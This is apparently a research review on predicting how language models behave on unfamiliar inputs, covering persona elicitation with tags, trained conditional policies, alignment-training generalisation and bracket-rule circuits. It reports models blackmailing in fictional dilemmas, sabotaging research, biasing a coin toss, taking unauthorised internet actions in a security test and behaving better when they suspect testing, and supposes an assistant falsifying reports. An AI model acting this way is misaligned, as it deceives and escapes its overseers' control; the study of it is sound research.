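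In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user tossed a coin to decide which of two tasks the Assistant would do. The model wrote the result that led to its preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. An earlier version of the model without assistant training showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences can therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

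The persona view can also be too flexible. Language models sometimes make mistakes that few people would, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limited ability to portray the character, just as a novelist who is bad at chemistry will write a chemist who gets things wrong. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but if it is applied to every failure to behave like a person, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the view. Marks and colleagues also accept that the view may become less accurate as developers do much more training after the text-prediction stage.

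### What each view predicts for a new situation

The stock-ordering assistant shows where the views differ.

| View | What a forecaster needs to know | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Which influences exist and what activates them | The assistant may be honest if writing the report resembles talking to a user, but not if the target is more prominent |
| Single goal | The goal, and what the model expects to happen | If the goal is a high score, the assistant falsifies the report whenever it expects to get away with it |
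| Persona | Which character the situation brings out | The assistant is honest as long as it remains in character, but may not be if the prompt reads like a story about a scheming machine |

A forecaster could test these predictions by changing only a detail that should make no difference, such as a label or the assistant's name. Under shard theory or the persona view, behaviour could change if the detail had been associated with a different influence or character. A model with a single goal should behave differently only if the detail changes what it expects to happen. Because this test can't separate shard theory from the persona view, the forecaster could also look at which behaviours change together. A cue that brings back one habit on its own suggests a shard, while a cue that also brings a name, a style and opinions on unrelated subjects suggests a persona.

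### Tags that bring out a persona

In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether harmless facts in a prompt could bring out a persona. They used questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life that didn't name him, including one about his birth in Austria near the German border. After about six of these facts, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time, and after about 15 it nearly always did. Its answers to unrelated questions also became less acceptable. Another model scored the values in them from 0 to 100, and after about ten facts the average for five questions had fallen from 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell from 91 to 74.

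Berczi and colleagues then mixed these facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no birthplace. They put tags around only the facts about Hitler. When the next question had tags, the model took on the persona almost every time. Without tags, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant. When they tagged the ordinary answers instead, the effect reversed. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the connection from the prompt.

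Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Berczi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when the tags were present, then tried to undo this by putting ordinary assistant answers in the prompt.

| Ordinary answers in the prompt | Model identifies as Hitler when tags are present |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| With tags | 0% |
| Without tags | 72% |

Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate estimates of which character it is for tagged and untagged text. They also argue, on weaker evidence, that the untagged answers strengthened the persona. If each figure is based on 100 answers, as in their prompting tests, the rise from 60 to 72 percent could be chance. It is much clearer that the untagged answers failed to weaken the persona. A developer who tested and corrected the model only without tags would have left the problem in place.

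Ordinary answers in the prompt restored less of the lost score after longer training. In a version without tags, they restored 68 percent of it after two passes through the training data, but only 14 percent after five.

These results fit the persona view better than a theory of separate habits, since facts about someone's birthplace and taste in music changed answers about ethics. But up to 90 examples in the prompt about German cities, Israeli dishes or old-fashioned names for birds had essentially no effect on the model's persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to point to a character who is well represented in the training text. Fine-tuning on the bird names does have broad effects, however. Marks and colleagues mention that after such training, a model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. A forecaster therefore can't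 assume that examples in a prompt will have the same effect as training on them.

### When training selects between two policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied how further training affects a model that already behaves in two ways. An earlier version, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to follow two policies, which are rules for how to respond to each kind of prompt. Each prompt was an easy multiple-choice science question with one of two tags in front.

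| Policy | Questions with tag A | Questions with tag B |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | answers correctly | refuses |
| "Bob" | refuses | answers correctly |

The model began each response with one of the two names, so the researchers could see which policy it was using. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, it used each policy about half the time, regardless of the question's tag.

Barzdukas and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy with tag A rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65 percent. With tag B, it fell from 40 percent to zero. The questions were the same with both tags, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge to answer them. It now adopted the Alice persona almost every time, and Alice refuses questions with tag B. Training with tag B had the opposite effect.

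The mathematics shows why nothing prevented this. If policy *i* has weight *w*_i and earns an average reward of *r*_i on the training questions, the model's average reward is

r̄ = Σ_i *w*_i · *r*_i

Each weight depends on an underlying score, and policies with higher scores have larger weights. Training to increase r̄ changes each score at the rate

*w*_i · (*r*_i − r̄)

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and with tag A Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The calculation doesn't use their behaviour with tag B.

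The formula also covers ties. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two always earn 1 while the third earns 0. Their weights then change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The gap between the first two widens, although both policies do equally well on the training questions. So when the training data don't determine which rule is right, training increases the lead of the policy that was more common at the start.

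Barzdukas and colleagues didn't include a policy that answers questions with either tag. Such a policy would have earned as much as Alice during training with tag A. If it had started with a larger weight, the model might have continued to answer questions with tag B. The drop to zero shows that successful training can ruin performance on other inputs, but not how often this happens when a model has better alternatives.

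The result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion weights. It also held when the researchers replaced the tags with a real difference between two collections of questions. In a larger version, they used six tags and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the tags. After training with three tags, the model correctly answered about 60 percent of the questions with those tags and none of the others.

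Another version used years as tags. The model had learned three policies, each of which answered questions up to a certain year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 got the model to answer questions from each of those years in turn. It never answered a question from 2027, because no policy in the mixture did so and the training didn't create one. Barzdukas and colleagues were thinking of a model that behaves well only on tasks from before its training ended. Regular retraining on recent tasks might keep moving that model's cutoff date later without removing the policy.

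They point out that a model with a hidden goal could produce the same pattern, but their small models needed no planning or intention to produce it. They also built the conditional policies deliberately, and say the models may not closely resemble failures that arise naturally.

### One constant change, different behaviour

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's behaviour can depend on a tag even if the model has not learned a rule of the form "if the tag is present, do this".

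Wang and colleagues studied fine-tuning that has unexpectedly broad effects. For instance, a model that learns to pick the risky option in a series of choices may also describe itself as a risk-taker. The researchers fine-tuned a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and measured what this added to the model's internal activity at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay almost entirely along one line. This meant the layer had mostly learned to add a single pattern, or vector, that pushed the model towards a general concept such as risk. Training such a vector directly, without the rest of the fine-tuning, had much the same effects.

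In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise, which seemed to require a conditional rule. They trained a single vector and added it at the last position of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still chose correctly nearly 100 percent of the time on new prompts of the familiar kind.

The vector probably works by changing what the attention heads search for, so that they use the trigger when it is present. When Wang and colleagues restored the heads' original search pattern at the last position, the trigger stopped working. The condition therefore came from the prompt and from mechanisms the model already had.

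This doesn't show that fine-tuning normally produces conditional behaviour in this way. Wang and colleagues trained the vector themselves, and they didn't compare the directions of the additions for the task with the trigger. The model also did badly when they asked it whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, as did models with ordinary fine-tuning. But a forecaster who compared the model before and after training would find the same change for every prompt and could wrongly conclude that the new behaviour would be the same everywhere.

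### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training is meant to make a model's behaviour fit the values its developers intend. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied why earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, the model works on its own with software tools and can reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools.

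They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved. The amounts are in millions of tokens (words or fragments of words).

| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss ethics and values | about 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 85 | about 1% |
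| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% or less |

Demonstrations of good behaviour in almost the same situation as the test helped surprisingly little. A dataset of advice to users worked much better for its size and gave the best overall result in a broader automated assessment. Yet this data resembles the test less, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misconduct rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written account of Claude's values.

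Training a model on situations like those in a test can make forecasts based on that test too optimistic. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail evaluation, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested on it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

Kutasov and colleagues think that where alignment training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text. They suggest that it treats the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. One result supporting this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's values and stories of AIs behaving well reduced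 the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

The effect of the name is hard to explain with a single goal, unless the name changes what the model expects to happen. The effect fits the persona view well, but shard theory could also explain it, with the name as a cue that activates what the model learned in alignment training. Either way, the model's connection to the persona seems incomplete. Models trained on Anthropic's account of Claude's values answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

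Part of the solution may be to vary the context in training. Kutasov and colleagues took conversations in which users made harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Training on this mixture improved behaviour in the dilemmas somewhat faster than training on simple conversations alone. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

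Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had shown earlier that the right training can carry over to very different situations, but this doesn't mean that most training does. It may also be getting harder to find out why a model behaved as it did. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there may be less text to show what influenced a decision.

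### What a model judges and what it does

If a model's values depend on context, asking the model about them may not reveal how it will act. In 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed this incident and similar ones partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

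Anthropic and the institute each investigated the incident. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes replays of the scenario. The conduct was no less frequent when researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet the model often judged such actions harmful when asked about them separately.

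All three views can explain this finding. A direct question might activate different influences from a technical task, or bring out the Assistant more strongly. A model with a single goal might recognise the harm and carry on because the goal mattered more. Whichever view is right, the finding shows that a forecaster can't rely on a questionnaire. A model's stated judgement is itself behaviour in a particular context, and an interview is a different context from a long task with tools.

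Newer Claude models behaved better in the replay, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. If the appearance of a test is itself a cue, some of the improvement might not carry over to situations that look real.

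## Why several heuristics would make new behaviour hard to predict

There is a more general reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use, and it applies even to a model that has no values and can't recognise a test:

1. A model holds several heuristics.
2. Context decides how much weight each one has.
3. Training fixes these weights only where the heuristics disagree on training inputs.
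4. Unfamiliar inputs bring missing, new or conflicting cues.

Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Passing tests in one format can be weak evidence of how a model will behave in others. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to follow the right rule everywhere or only on prompts in a certain format. The model then passes 1,000 tests, all in that format. It would pass them in either case, so the two possibilities remain equally likely. A single test in another format could do more to distinguish them than all 1,000 did. Those tests do show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails on less than about 0.3 percent of prompts in the tested format.

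*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda, uses the term "behavioural degeneracy" for the problem that different motives could explain the same behaviour. A model with a single wrong rule could also pass its tests and fail elsewhere, but one well-chosen test might expose the rule.

The grammar networks and the models that responded to reversed labels support the first two premises for some tasks. But finding two circuits in a network is not enough to show that it has two heuristics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit search can return structurally different circuits for slightly different inputs, even though the circuits compute the same function. The subnetworks that Ahuja and colleagues found are better evidence because they gave opposite answers.

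### What the training loss leaves open

The premise about training is easiest to check with numbers. Suppose a network blends heuristics A and B, and A has a weight of *w*. On every training pair, each heuristic gives the correct city a probability of 90 percent. The network's probability is then

0.9 · *w* + 0.9 · (1 − *w*) = 0.9

The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.105 for any *w*. Suppose that on a new pair, A gives Hamburg 90 percent, B gives it 10 percent, and Hamburg is correct.

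| Weight of A | Penalty on each training pair | Probability of Hamburg on the new pair | Penalty on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | 90% | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.105 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0% | 0.105 | 10% | 2.303 |

The training loss gives no reason to prefer one row to another. This is underdetermination again, applied to the weights of the heuristics.

A few training pairs that separate the heuristics would change this, but perhaps slowly. If one pair in 1,000 were like the new one, using A alone would lower the average loss by only about 0.002 compared with using B alone. Over a long training run, that difference could be enough. But if all these pairs carried the same tag, the network could learn to use A when the tag was present, and training still wouldn't determine its weights for untagged pairs.

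The premise therefore holds for the training loss. But other influences on training could leave a network with only one heuristic, or consistently favour a particular one.

### Whether regularisation leaves one rule

Regularisation methods discourage a network from becoming more complicated than it needs to be. One common method adds the squares of the network's weights to the loss. Whether this removes rules the network could do without depends on how the network computes them.

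In a very simple case, a rule's contribution to the answer passes through a chain of *L* weights, which multiply together. The smallest penalty for a contribution of size *c* is

*L* · *c*^(2/*L*)

Suppose two rules agree on all the training data, and their contributions have to add up to 1.

| Weights in each chain | Penalty for one rule contributing 1 | Penalty for two rules contributing ½ each |
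|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

With one weight per rule, the regularisation penalty is lower for keeping both rules than for keeping one. With two weights per rule, the penalty is the same either way, and with three it is lower for a single rule. Rules in real networks share parts and interact, so we can't use these figures to predict what a language model will do. But they do show that regularisation doesn't necessarily leave only one rule.

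Sometimes one rule does come to dominate. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes small networks with room for three circuits, each able to solve the same task. The researchers rebuilt each trained network with one circuit at a time and identified the dominant circuit as the one that gave the lowest error. Which circuit dominated depended on the network's starting weights, so a developer could not have predicted it from the training data alone.

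Even if a preference for simplicity always left a single rule, that rule could be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" classifies all of these strings correctly and can be shorter to write down than the general rule, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

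They also use a standard guarantee for learners that choose the shortest rule consistent with their training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on familiar inputs ≤ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

where *k* is the length of the learned rule in bits and *n* is the number of training examples. For 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.70 percent for a rule of 1,000 bits and 0.35 percent for a shortcut of 500 bits. The shortcut has the better guarantee on familiar inputs, although it may fail on everything else.

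### When varied data favour the general rule

A developer may be able to make the general rule the easier one to learn. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on puzzles that each had one worked example, in the pattern ABA or ABB, and a second example to complete in the same pattern. The puzzles used arbitrary symbols, but in a version with words, a network shown "cat dog dog" would have to complete "sun hat" with "hat".

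In some versions of the training data, every symbol had a fixed role. For instance, "cat" and "sun" might appear only as A, and "dog" and "hat" only as B. A network could then use a shortcut, repeating the first word of the unfinished example if the third word had only appeared as A, and the second word otherwise. The test reversed the roles, so "cat" and "sun" would appear as B, and "dog" and "hat" as A.

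| | Puzzle | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, ABB | cat dog dog, sun hat | hat | hat |
| Training, ABA | cat dog cat, sun hat | sun | sun |
| Reversed, ABB | dog cat cat, hat sun | sun | hat |
| Reversed, ABA | dog cat dog, hat sun | hat | sun |

All the networks did well on familiar puzzles. Those trained with fixed roles failed the reversed test when the vocabulary had only 100 symbols, but with a much larger vocabulary, networks passed it even if every symbol had a fixed role in training. This is probably because the shortcut requires learning each symbol's role separately, while comparing symbols takes no more learning with 10,000 symbols than with 100.

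This result is evidence against a strong version of the premise about training. The general rule and the shortcut agreed on every training puzzle, yet training reliably produced the general rule when the vocabulary was large. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict which rule a model will learn from how hard each one is to learn, even when both have the same training loss.

Li and Webb also changed the networks' internal activity at the third symbol so that it represented the opposite pattern, and measured how often the answer changed to match. This "flip rate" was near zero with 200 training examples and reached 100 percent with 100,000. For networks that had just mastered the task, it was 5 percent with a vocabulary of 100 and close to 100 percent with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5 to 95 percent with the vocabulary of 100. The type of network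 mattered much less, and even one without attention heads reached 100 percent.

The timing of a test can also matter. With vocabularies of 50 and 100, networks first solved the puzzles by a statistical method, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. At a vocabulary of 50, this took about 6.5 times as long as mastering the task. A network with 0.5 million weights instead of 86 million took longer to master the task but already had a flip rate of 96 percent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical method. None of the networks had a penalty on large weights, so such a penalty can't have caused the late change.

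A high flip rate shows that the general rule controls the answer, but the older method could remain as a suppressed heuristic. Variety also had a weaker effect in a second task, where networks had to link names with attributes. Fixed roles lowered the flip rate there from 100 to 44 percent, instead of to almost zero. Li and Webb used small networks with no other training, and they leave open how these changes happen in large models that learn from mixed data.

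### Missing, new and conflicting cues

Plaut argues that a change in the kind of input is inevitable for any system that people use in general settings. The effect of such a change on the weights depends on how it alters the cues. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 for heuristic A when there are no cues. In training, every prompt that called for B had two cues, a tag and a special format. Each cue was nine times as likely to appear when B was appropriate as when A was. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, they are as follows.

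| Cues in the prompt | Odds, A to B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and format | 1 to 9 | 90% |
| Tag only | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Neither | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Tag, format and a cue nine times as likely under A | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A forecaster who knew the cues and their strength could calculate these weights. A new cue is a harder case because no training example has determined how likely it is under either heuristic. The network will still respond to it, perhaps because it resembles a cue from training.

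Unfamiliar inputs may still produce regular behaviour. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* proposes several patterns. A model may return to its baseline behaviour if it can't extract any useful information from an input. If the input is a new mixture of familiar features, the model may blend the behaviours that go with the closest familiar inputs. Given an extreme value, it may behave as it would at the edge of its training range. On inputs that fine-tuning didn't cover, it may go back to heuristics from its earlier training. These patterns are speculative, and a forecaster would also have to decide which one fits a given input. A conversation in an unusual format could fit two or three.

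Conflicting cues don't always cause problems, especially if one is an explicit instruction. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, includes episodes in which the model is given social norms to follow. The researchers reversed the norms to check whether models were following them or relying on prior knowledge. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones. Current models can evidently follow a stated rule even when it conflicts with their prior knowledge. However, a stated rule is a strong and familiar cue, so this result doesn't show how models weigh two weak, unstated cues.

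### Hiding irrelevant context

If a model can't see a misleading cue, it can't use it. Yang and colleagues tested this with networks that calculated expressions such as

add(square(double(2)), 1)

and kept only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One network saw everything it had written so far. The other, a recursive model, started a fresh context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back. Both had the same six-layer design and trained on the same calculations.

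The networks were almost equally good at familiar problems, but not at problems that took more written steps.

| Length of the written calculation, relative to the training limit | Correct with subproblems isolated | Correct with everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Yang and colleagues then added shortcuts to the training data. In one version, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so a network could copy it. In the test, the two were no longer linked. The network trained with everything visible was right 7 percent of the time and copied the number 93 percent of the time, while the recursive model was right 87 percent of the time. Across six kinds of shortcut, accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 15 percent with everything visible and from 86 to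 99.7 percent with isolated subproblems.

The reason is simple. Let Π(x) be the part of the text *x* that the network can see, and *g* the rule it has learned. Then

if Π(x) = Π(x′), then *g*(Π(x)) = *g*(Π(x′))

A recursive model receives only the current subproblem as input, so nothing outside it can change the weights of the model's heuristics. If the model solved a subproblem correctly in training, it will therefore solve it correctly inside any larger problem, whether it has one heuristic or ten.

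The guarantee doesn't cover new subproblems. In the longest calculations, some subproblems were longer than any in training, and the recursive model's accuracy fell. The method also depends on someone knowing which parts of the context are irrelevant. In arithmetic this is clear, since the square of 4 is the same wherever it occurs. For an assistant that orders stock, an earlier message might be a distraction or might explain why the order is illegal, and hiding that message could do harm.

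### People and networks as selectors

People have a reason to select that a network may lack. Someone who uses both take-the-best and weighted adding on the same problem has to spend time on both. In a transformer, every block adds its output to a shared stream of activity, as Gibson and colleagues describe. Several circuits can therefore contribute to an answer in one pass through the network, and the pass takes about as long whichever of them matter. In terms of the value of computation, the cost of time is the same for every heuristic and cancels out:

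VOC(A) − VOC(B) = E[U | A] − E[U | B]

There is therefore little reason to expect a network to use simpler rules in a single pass just because people do under time pressure. The finding that people learn which cues go with which heuristic is more relevant. In the banker task, the heuristics gave different answers, so people had an incentive to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Training puts a similar pressure on a network whenever its heuristics disagree. Running an extra heuristic takes a network almost no extra computation, so blending may also be more common in networks than in people.

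Each rule a network learns during training takes up some of its capacity, which seems to be why Li and Webb's smallest network did not learn the statistical method.

Human shortcuts can also reach a model through its training data. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) points out that people who judge answers often stop searching early and that irrelevant alternatives affect their preferences. Developers train models on such judgements. If hurried raters preferred answers that sounded confident, for example, a model could learn to sound confident even though it was under no time pressure.

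People and deployed models also respond differently to mistakes. A person whose usual method fails in a new job will probably notice eventually and try another. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation unless the prompt contains a correction. The difference is smaller over short periods, because most of Bröder and Schiffer's participants kept their old strategy after the payoffs changed, and a model can adapt within a conversation through in-context learning.

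Fixed weights make one part of forecasting a model's behaviour easier. A researcher can give the model the same problem twice, changing a single cue, and know that the first attempt did not affect the second. A person would remember the problem and might change strategy as a result.

### Reasoning in written steps

Models that write out their reasoning are under some of the same constraints as people. Every step takes time and money, so a model can't try every method it has learned on a problem. It has to start with one and eventually stop. A length limit could also interrupt a long calculation, as a deadline does for people. If a developer rewards correct answers and penalises long ones, a model can earn more reward by using slow methods only on problems where they help. Researchers could test this directly by varying the penalty for each step while keeping the problems the same, as experiments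 on people have varied the time available.

However, this disadvantage applies to the written text, not to the computation inside the network that produces each word. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions evidence that when a model reasons in writing, several pathways contribute to the answer at once: one draws on the reasoning so far, another on the question, and another on examples in the prompt. A model could therefore follow one method in its written reasoning and still combine several sources when it gives its answer.

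Written steps also create new context. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same question can begin differently. The opening of each attempt then acts as a cue for the rest, so the model could use different heuristics even though the question is the same. The calculations that misled Yang and colleagues' networks were written steps of this kind.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

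Leading models give inconsistent answers to simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on single tries, but their average fell to 86 percent when the scoring required consistency across repeats and variants.

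Part of this drop is a matter of arithmetic. As Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass

0.97^16 ≈ 61 percent

of the families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. The questions are also not a random sample of easy ones. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. People found the questions less trivial than the name suggests, too: Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt.

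The result shows that a correct answer only imperfectly predicts whether a model will get an almost identical question right, but it doesn't show that the models switched heuristics. Suppose two models each get 12 of the 16 answers in a family right. One is always right on three variants and always wrong on the fourth, while the other is right three times out of four on every variant. Both fail the family, but only the first model's errors depend on the wording or the picture. Even that model might not have switched heuristics, because the fourth variant might simply be harder, for instance if it has more mugs to count.

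A model's results can vary widely across repeated attempts at the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a test in which models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94 percent of the tasks but every time on only 18 percent. The tasks were the same each time, so a change of cue in the instructions can't explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra was much steadier, succeeding on 58 percent of single attempts and solving 47 percent of the tasks every time.

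About 73 percent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, which also suggests a simpler explanation for many of the failures. A model that can barely make out a detail may read it correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next while using the same method both times. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 questions (58 percent) include a picture, so questions with pictures produced errors at least about twice as often as the rest.

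Extra reasoning helped much less with these visual errors than with text. If a model's selector had learned how much its written steps help, the model should reason at length about the text questions and much less about many of the pictures. To find evidence of switching, researchers would have to compare the model's methods as well as its scores, and show that a particular cue changes the method on questions of equal difficulty.

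## Methods for forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Forecasts of a model's behaviour on an unfamiliar input can start from the model's internals, its training history, or what people expect after seeing some of its answers. Callaway and colleagues' forecasts for one-shot games and Wurgaft and colleagues' forecasts for small networks used history, but they mainly covered new inputs of a familiar kind. Forecasting is harder when rules that agreed throughout training give different answers on a new input.

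### Counting brackets or matching them

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with 270 small transformers that had to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match one that opened earlier. The test used 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

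| String | Used in | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First bracket opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | training | true | true | yes |
| `(()((` | training | false | false | yes |
| `)()` | training | false | false | no |
| `())(` | test | true | false | yes |
| `)(()` | test | true | false | no |

The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. For every combination of settings, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 270 correctly labelled at least 99 percent of new strings of the familiar kinds. On the test strings, a network that follows the counting rule should always answer "true", and one that follows the nesting rule should always answer "false".

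The researchers grouped the networks by their answers to the test strings and found three clusters. Networks in one cluster answered "true" almost every time, and those in another mostly answered "false". The third contained 12 networks whose answers seemed to depend only on the first bracket. They answered "true" if it was an opening bracket and "false" if it was a closing one.

The results are less clear-cut than Li and colleagues suggest when they take the clusters as support for the idea that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. On the test strings, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, but only 3 always followed the nesting rule, and 28 followed it at least 90 percent of the time. Many others, especially those with three layers, fell between the two rules.

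A forecaster could have partly predicted the networks' behaviour from their architecture, without looking inside them. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, while most two-layer networks came close to it. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, all followed the rule on more than 60 percent of the test strings. But changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples could also make a large difference, in the most extreme cases moving a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

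### A heuristic that shows only on unfamiliar strings

The 12 networks in the third cluster can't have used the first bracket alone on familiar strings. Half of the training strings were false, and about half of those began with an opening bracket, so this heuristic would have been right only about 75 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic was left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but it still determined their answers on unfamiliar ones.

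Two findings support this explanation. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have passed through a stage in which they classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket. Also, all 12 networks were trained without weight decay, the penalty on large weights that tends to remove unnecessary circuits. One-layer networks trained with weight decay always ended up with the counting rule.

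However, a simpler rule could describe the same behaviour: the network answers "true" only if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule is right on every training string, because a properly nested string always begins with an opening bracket. On the test strings the counts are always equal, so only the first bracket affects the answer. The network would therefore seem to change heuristics even though it made the same two checks on every string.

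No further test string could decide between these descriptions. Every string satisfies both rules, neither rule or only the counting rule, and the two descriptions predict the same answer in all three cases. Researchers would have to look inside the networks to see whether the first-bracket check is also active on familiar strings. Either way, the check is a suppressed heuristic in the sense that it doesn't show in behaviour on familiar strings. But it is clear evidence of switching only if the network reduces the check's influence on those strings.

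The third cluster also shows that a list of candidate rules can be incomplete. Counting and nesting both fit the training data, but a forecaster using either rule would have been wrong about these 12 networks on roughly half of the test strings.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. They measured how much attention each head paid to each bracket at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They then compared this with the bracket's depth:

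depth = opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far

In `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. A negative depth means a closing bracket has appeared with no earlier opening bracket to match it. A string is therefore properly nested if the counts are equal and the depth never falls below zero.

Some heads consistently separated the brackets with negative depths from the rest by paying more attention to one group than to the other. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both kinds of depth. They distinguished two main types. Negative-depth detectors always attend more to brackets with negative depths. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attend more to the rest.

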